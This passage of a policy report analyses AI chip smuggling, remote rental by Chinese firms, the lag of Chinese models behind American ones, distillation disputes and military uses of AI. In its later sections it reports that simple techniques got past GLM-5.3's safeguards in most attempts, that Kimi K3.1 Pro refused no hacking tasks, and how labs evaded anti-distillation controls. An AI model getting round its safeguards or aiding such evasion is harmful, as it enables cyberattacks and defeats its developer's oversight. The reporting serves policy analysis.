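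Averaging the two simulations gives the headline figure of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of that range is higher than the low end of either simulation's range (180,000 and 230,000) because a very low draw from one rarely coincides with a very low draw from the other. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range, because both methods draw on newspaper investigations and some of the same brokers appear in both sets of cases, so the two estimates may share the same mistakes.

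If 660,000 chips were smuggled, they would make up roughly a third of the compute located in China. The share would be about a fifth at the low end of the estimate and more than half at the high end.

### How well other estimates agree

CNAS estimated smuggling for 2024, and ChinaTalk extended the work to 2025. Epoch AI's medians are higher in both years:

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
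|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI counts 24 to 30 percent more chips but about 54 percent more computing power, because it assumes that smugglers handled newer models. The evidence for 2025 supports that assumption. The *Financial Times* found that Nvidia's B200, which has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, was the model Chinese buyers wanted most and could get most easily.

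The three estimates fall within one another's ranges, but this is weak confirmation because both later ones build on the CNAS model. The estimates also depend heavily on individual cases. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of the Supermicro charges.

Customs records offer a more independent check. When two countries trade, both record the shipments, so their figures should roughly match. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because an exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide the shipment and the importer in China doesn't. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than a quarter of the 660,000,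 through Malaysia alone. But trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through free-trade zones or customs offices classifying them differently.

Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics chips in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Some of those chips may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also equipping large data centers of its own.

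Seizures have been tiny compared with the gap in the trade records. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes how customs officers stopped 72 falsely described servers bound for another Asian country. The servers were worth 0.4 percent of that gap.

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign country or person. A customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia without the chip leaving the country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide, traces the legal position to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014.

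Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated that requirement in guidance from May 2026, but it did not tell data center operators acting in good faith to shut down. A Malaysian or American company could therefore own the chips and rent them to a Chinese one.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited this by requiring licenses for chips sent to most of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it and did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies use, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

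ChinaTalk's least certain estimate is its figure of about a million rented H100-equivalents. The biggest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, linked to ByteDance and the American company Oracle. The estimate also includes Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia and a multiplier to account for undiscovered sites. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would answer.

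In a companion article, ChinaTalk worked backward from how much AI China uses and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the article appears to count idle time twice. It estimates that running models for users keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. It divides this by 55 percent, because installed chips are often idle, and adds 128,000 for training, for a total of 558,000. It then divides that total by 20 percent, its guess for the share of all China's chips in use at a given moment. Dividing only the chips in use by 20 percent, with training averaged over the year, gives about 1.4 million. The result also depends heavily on the guess. ChinaTalk's method gives 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

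Reuters reports that Chinese companies have used data centers in Thailand and Malaysia for training. ChinaTalk doubts that companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data center. But the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another, inside the same building.

Renting has a more serious drawback for a military, which is that somebody else controls the machines. The owner can cut off a customer, Washington can order it to, and an army would be reckless to put secret intelligence on rented machines. Smuggled chips are inside China, where no foreign government can switch them off, although Nvidia won't repair them. Renting helps the Chinese military mainly by letting companies develop models that the military can later run on chips at home.

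### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling chips and openly rents computing power to Chinese companies, so it became the test of how seriously Washington took both practices. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, buying $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS also found that the company's complex ownership may lead back to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

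The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

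The affair became a political crisis in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who had led Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then disclosed that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which keeps the list, had not added it. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

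On November 16, days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the administration released a rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote it, but it came out under the Commerce Department's name. It took effect three days later.

The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that the chip rules use. An H100 scores 15,832 points, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Linked data centers count as one. Operators that already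 serve such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk losing access to future chips.

A separate license requirement now covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of smuggling. It applies whoever the final customer is, but American companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or tighter export rules. The rule finally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule as well.

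Recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or product to show someone next, are exempt from the license for data centers that serve Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's companion article estimates that they need the equivalent of only about 30,000 H100s, so the exemption would be small if everyone used it honestly. But ByteDance needs chips both to recommend videos and to develop its models. Much of the same hardware can do either job, so an inspector can't tell how the chips are being used just by counting them.

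How much the rule reduces renting will depend on which licenses officials grant. They will review case by case the applications for data centers that serve Chinese companies, with no stated presumption of denial. The department that held back from blacklisting Megaspeed will make the decisions. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, nevertheless told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting one company would have.

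### Tracking chips after the sale

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, aims to curb smuggling by requiring a way to check where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and electronic location checks as possible methods. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do it.

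The bill might accomplish little if the Commerce Department chose the weakest method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced. An owner with advance notice could move incriminating hardware before inspectors arrive. That version also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and covers only chips exported or transferred after that.

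Inspections have a mixed record. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed revealed the missing chips only after they had gone. A $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips among those diverted to China.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill on December 8. The text includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the defense bill within days. As of December 9, it still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House has passed a separate bill to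 extend export controls to remote access. That bill would put the principle behind the November rule into a statute, which a later administration could not simply withdraw.

### A failed policy or an enforcement gap

Critics can point out that smuggling grew as the rules tightened. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power triples between 2024 and 2025, partly because the chips became more powerful, but the number of chips also rose by about two-thirds. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China by July. Demand on the gray market seemed to weaken when the US government allowed H20 sales again. A ban raises the price smugglers can charge, so some of the banned chips will still reach buyers illegally.

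Still, much of the leakage happened where the US government was barely trying to stop it. Renting was legal, so it doesn't show that the controls failed. The known smuggling is concentrated in a few very large orders, which are easier to investigate than thousands of small ones, and Nvidia makes most of the chips involved. The government could probably narrow this enforcement gap substantially, but it has so far been reluctant to because enforcement reduces American companies' sales and complicates its dealings with Beijing.

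ChinaTalk's figures give a rough idea of the effect of narrowing it. Without smuggled or rented chips, China would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million. In the earlier illustration, where each side's compute grew fourfold a year, halving a country's compute put it six months further behind and halved the number of copies of a model it could run. The real effect would be smaller, because some smuggling would continue.

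Even with smuggling and renting, China has about an eighth of the world's AI compute by ChinaTalk's count. The two have not erased the American lead, but they make it impossible to prevent China from training a frontier model. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips, and Epoch AI's low estimate of the number smuggled is several times that. Better enforcement can't recover those chips, but a foreign data center can cut off a Chinese customer as soon as the US government refuses the license.

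## How far behind Chinese models are, and why the gap is smaller than the chip gap

The best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by three to eight months, depending on the test. Based on the difference in chips, we would expect a gap of about a year. Several things could explain why it is smaller, and tighter chip controls would affect only some of them.

### Measuring the gap

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first public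 closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days between the two releases. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Kimi scores 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

By December 3 the figure was 93 days, or about three months, though neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and measured to that date the lag was only 52 days. Earlier lags were of similar size. Raschka gets 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average of four months for the first part of 2026.

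Raschka counts only models the public can use, and he warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American lab had a model at Kimi's level three months before releasing it, the real lead would be six months. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but nobody outside the companies can compare the two countries' private models.

The gap is wider in cyber operations, which matter more to armed forces than most of what general tests cover. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best of them at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the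 scores come from only a few tests. The index includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations, so it captures a little of what Raschka's method leaves out. But GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when Z.ai announced it in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week after the estimate.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar figures in its own tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well at attacking three new simulated corporate networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, five months before Kimi's weights came out.

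A model can look close to the frontier on one test and far from it on another. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The researchers also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best American models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choosing, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them.

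### Tests that favor the follower

The clearest evidence that common benchmarks understate the gap comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 by CAISI (2026). On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's set, which includes tests that developers can't see in advance, it was about eight months behind. A few of the scores show where the difference arises:

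| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | Only to a few outsiders | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software between programming languages (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models for a familiar style of test. Easy tests also hide differences, because a model that already scores 100 percent can't extend its lead. CAISI is part of the US government, which may want to see an American lead, but it committed to its tests before it had the results. It also reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on the science questions, which makes a faulty setup less likely.

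*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. If the index that Raschka uses understates the gap by the same amount, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about seven months behind rather than three. However, whether a benchmark is public or private doesn't explain every difference in results. CAISI rated Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 about equal overall to an American model from December 2025, but about equal in cyber operations to one from February 2026.

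### What the chip gap predicts

A simple model turns a difference in compute into a delay. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower. Suppose also that both sides' effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, where effective compute means the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. The follower catches up with the leader's present position once it has grown *R*-fold, which takes

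delay in years = ln *R* / ln *G*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 72 percent of new compute going to the United States and 10 percent to China, *R* is 7.2. For hardware growth, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Efficiency gains are much harder to measure because labs keep their best methods secret. If efficiency triples each year, which is only an assumption, *G* is 7.5 and the delay is about 12 months. Other assumptions give other delays:

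| Efficiency gain per year | *G* | Delay when *R* = 7.2 | Added by doubling *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 | 15 months | 5.2 months |
| 3-fold | 7.5 | 12 months | 4.1 months |
| 6-fold | 15 | 9 months | 3.1 months |
| 10-fold | 25 | 7 months | 2.6 months |

Faster efficiency gains shorten the delay because the follower can make up for having fewer chips sooner. But they can't plausibly explain a three-month gap by themselves, since efficiency would have to improve more than a thousandfold a year.

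The lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, so a long lead requires a very large advantage. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage for 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. At a *G* of 7.5, that would add four months to the lead. A lead of 24 months, the upper end of what Anthropic hopes for, would require the United States to have 56 times as much compute as China.

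The model assumes that capability depends only on compute, not on data or talent, and that *R* stays constant. It also assumes that both sides learn each efficiency method at the same time. If Chinese labs learned them six months late, the delay would grow from 12 months to 15. Most importantly, the model ignores the fact that no lab trains on a whole country's chips.

### Where the missing months go

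Doubling *R* adds about four months to the lag, so halving the effective difference in compute removes about four. Cutting the lag from a year to three months therefore takes slightly more than two halvings, and cutting it to seven months takes slightly more than one.

Rented chips partly explain why Chinese models are less far behind than the chip gap predicts. The national shares are based on where chips are located, so they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere. By ChinaTalk's figures, renting gives those companies 56 percent more compute than China has at home, which would cut the predicted delay by almost three months. If the customs records behind the shares also missed every smuggled chip, including those chips would cut the delay by another month or two. The American rule on remote access from November 2026 targets these rentals.

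The share of national compute that each leading lab uses for training may account for more. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They use it to serve cloud customers, choose advertisements and train several competing models. If the leading American lab trained on a tenth of its country's compute and the leading Chinese lab on a fifth, *R* would be half as large as the national totals imply. These shares are only illustrative, because the labs don't publish the real ones. Epoch AI also reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With fewer paying customers, they might use a larger share of their chips for training, but they also have less money to buy chips.

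Having more chips doesn't guarantee a better model. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323 on Raschka's index, 14 points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Followers also learn from what leaders publish. The formula already assumes that everyone shares the same methods, so publication mostly prevents a longer delay. But a leader uses compute on experiments that fail, and a follower who reads about the successful ones can skip many of the failures. Competitors may learn that an approach is worth pursuing even from a paper that gives no details. Chip controls do little to prevent this learning, and leaders learn from Chinese labs too, because those labs also publish.

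These numbers are rough, but after accounting for rented chips, the predicted delay is about nine months. If the true gap is seven months, distillation, concentration and borrowed methods together have to explain only two months, the same effect as giving China 40 percent more compute. If the true gap is three months, they have to explain six, the same effect as almost tripling its compute. The case for distillation as the main cause therefore depends partly on trusting the benchmarks on which Chinese models look best.

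### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

To distill a model, a developer sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable. The stronger model's developer may have spent a lot of compute on trial and error to get such answers, while the copier pays only for the queries. But the copier still needs a capable model to start from, and it can't copy a model it can't query.

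Distillation is also an ordinary technique that American labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The February post accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

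The US government took up the accusation in July, when a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, starting no later than the end of 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

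Moonshot replies that Kimi K3 improved because of original work on its architecture. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, lists several of the innovations, including a new training algorithm and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to one another. The commentary adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved further after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation. The Chinese government has warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

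Moonshot's answer doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can design a better architecture and also train it on the output of another company's model. But by Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Kimi K3 came out, and Anthropic had its two most capable models offline for about half of that time. Copying Fable could therefore have affected only the final stage of Kimi K3's training. A relatively small number of good examples helps most at that stage, so the White House accusation may still be true, but it can't explain how Moonshot built the rest of the model.

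The Decoder sees Kimi K3's poor cyber results as support for the distillation accusations. American models refuse many hacking requests, which may leave a copier with few good examples. But Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, and its overall lag when the weights came out was 64 days, compared with 95 for Kimi K3. These results are evidence against the view that Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation. They aren't conclusive, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defenses improved. A lab can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale considers much harder to stop than direct copying.

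Whether distillation is theft is a separate dispute. Anthropic says the Chinese labs violated its terms of service and its ban on customers in certain regions. Fortune (2026) asks where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Johnson points out that it is unclear who owns the data in AI systems.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that sells access to a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses these controls when it publishes the weights. Z.ai admitted this about GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking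 tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than many real targets. The one it used to test Kimi K3 had no active defenders, and AISI had deliberately left a way in. Epoch AI ran a test that was closer to a real attack. It gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used these fixes to find the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

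Any army with suitable chips can run an open-weight model on its own secure computers, where neither Beijing nor Washington can cut it off. In 2025, research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The chip gap still limits how many copies an army can run.

Defenders benefit as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on American models blocked the work. The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders a period with better tools than attackers have. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted organizations in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that similar abilities were available to everyone.

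### Export controls on models

The US government has much less experience controlling models than chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but it exempted open-weight ones. US export law generally doesn't cover information that its owner has made public, so weights that a developer publishes are largely exempt.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order applied even to a foreign national in California who used the models on Anthropic's servers and never received the weights. It was probably based on nationality because export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models until July 1, which also affected American customers.

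The order could protect the American lead by keeping foreign users from applying the models directly and foreign labs from distilling them. It did nothing about Chinese models, and Z.ai's release the next day gave users an alternative. Two weeks later, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that downloadable models had made limits on access pointless. That goes too far, because GLM-5.2 was several months behind the models that Anthropic withdrew, and the head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders shows that even a few months can be useful. But a restriction like this has to be narrow enough that the country imposing it can keep using its own models.

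Controls aimed at distillation are narrower, and companies already apply some of them by looking for suspicious patterns of use and closing accounts. According to the September advisory, Chinese labs respond by spreading requests over many providers, switching to another when one blocks them, and going through resellers that hide who the customer is. A developer could also hide more of a model's reasoning or limit how much each customer can ask, but this would make the product worse for honest customers, who want the same answers that competitors want to copy.

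Fedasiuk (2026) observes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Kimi K3 made the unsettled arguments over distillation and open weights urgent. By August the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. Such rules could keep American companies from publishing weights or using Chinese models, but they couldn't recall the copies that people elsewhere had already downloaded. The surest way to keep a rival from copying a model is not to release it, but then the developer earns nothing from selling access, and its own country's armed forces benefit only if it gives them the model separately.

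## How AI models become military power

An army with a good model still has to connect it to sensors and weapons, give it data that officers trust, and train people to act on its output. Some military uses depend heavily on the quality of the model or the number of chips, while others depend little on either.

| Use | What it runs on | What else it needs | What chip controls can do |
|---|---|---|---|
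| Drone guidance | A small model on a cheap chip in the drone | Parts, training video, pilots | Almost nothing |
| Decision support at headquarters | A good language model on hundreds or thousands of data center chips | Secure, current data from many sensors | Delay better models by months; limit only very heavy use |
| Large-scale cyber operations | A strong model with many copies running at once | Knowledge of the target, skilled operators | Delay the strongest models; limit how much software they can search |

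### Small chips on drones

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Some drones therefore carry a guidance module that can finish the flight without the pilot. The pilot marks the target while the picture is still clear, and the software then finds the same shape in each new video frame and steers toward it. The AI model in this software is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model and runs on a circuit board smaller than a credit card.

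Russia obtains small AI computing boards despite much broader sanctions than China faces. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module for robots. Nvidia advertised one common version at 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would give it a score of 800 under the US chip rules, a sixth of the main threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary laptops.

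In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on his time as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and others. He finds that drones still need a lot of help from their pilots. He also warns that the United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without replacements for Chinese components, and those replacements don't yet exist. China could therefore withhold parts needed for these drones.

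### Targeting in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, helps US commanders find targets and plan strikes. During the war with Iran in early 2026, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can also choose a weapon or aircraft for a target, order the strike and watch the result.

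US Central Command ran Anthropic's Claude inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it helped generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Tech Brew reports that about 20 people could do target identification work that took 2,000 analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

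Maven's use of AI models takes little computing power. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* puts it at 20 billion tokens a day, or about 230,000 a second. An H100 running a large model for many users at once might plausibly handle 1,000 tokens a second, though the rate varies a great deal. At that rate, about 230 chips would cover the average load. At 100 tokens a second it would take 2,300, which is less than 0.1 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use.

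Decision support does need advanced chips, as Bresnick says, but few enough that a government can reserve them for its army. Chip controls could still limit an army that used AI much more heavily. If its officers gave long tasks to thousands of AI agents and usage rose a hundredfold, it would need 23,000 to 230,000 chips by the same calculation.

Generating many targets doesn't require a frontier model. A former Israeli chief of staff said that a system in use in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, produced about 100 targets a day, where Israel had previously produced about 50 a year. In Iran, aircraft and munitions seem to have been scarcer than targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book that puts Maven's peak at 5,000 targets in a day, while American forces averaged about 340 strikes a day.

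Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without bringing strategic success. News organizations found destroyed civilian buildings, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. Software errors are hard to distinguish from outdated intelligence or human misjudgment, but faster targeting leaves less time to catch any of them.

Ukraine's Delta system, which gives units a shared picture of the battlefield, is further evidence that data and practice matter more than chips. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the Senate that the Army could not match it, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). The United States has better models and vastly more compute, but Ukraine has had years of war in which soldiers could tell developers what failed.

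### Cyber operations at scale

Cyber operations depend more on the quality of the model, because an attack on a network is a long chain of steps. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 95 percent of the time, and cannot retry, completes the chain in 19 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it completes the chain in 72 percent. A small lead in reliability can therefore greatly increase the share of attacks that succeed.

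Running many copies of a model costs relatively little. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in the British government's tests cost $42, so 10,000 would cost $420,000. Attacks on real networks might cost more because those networks have defenders, but even at a hundred times the price the total would be $42 million, less than one modern fighter jet. Chip controls can't prevent China from mounting attacks on that scale. They matter more when both sides are searching huge amounts of software for unknown flaws, because the side with more copies can examine more code before the other finds and repairs the same flaws.

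### What Chinese procurement records show

The Georgetown University study of procurement documents that Bresnick describes is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset themselves. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and many gave the supplier only three to six months.

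A tender shows that a unit publicly asked for something, but not that anyone delivered it, that it worked or that soldiers use it. Contract awards are stronger evidence because a supplier has at least agreed to do the job. CSET found 2,857 AI-related award notices for the same two years, spread across 1,560 organizations. Both collections leave out classified projects. The tenders are also meant to attract companies new to military work, so they may overstate the role of cheap commercial technology.

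WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Just over 540 of them name a specific AI chip, including 177 that name the A100 and 58 that name the H100. Some of the A100 records may date from before October 2022, when the US government restricted the chip's export. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run a well-known password-cracking program.

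WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, overstates its evidence by using the word "acquiring" in the title of its report. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records don't show whether restricted chips reached the military. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers, which suggests the controls caused real difficulty.

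Nvidia answers that China has enough domestic chips for its military "with millions to spare," and dismisses the idea that the military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs." The tenders are for far more than a few dozen. But Huawei can't make enough chips even for its Chinese customers, so it is implausible that China has millions to spare. Nvidia's point about priority is stronger, because Beijing can supply the military first and leave civilian companies with the shortage.

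Military requests for AI chips are often small. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a military laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to study radar and infrared signatures with Chinese language models. The larger of its two models had 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 140 gigabytes and fit on two H100s, so the laboratory could have run eight copies of the model.

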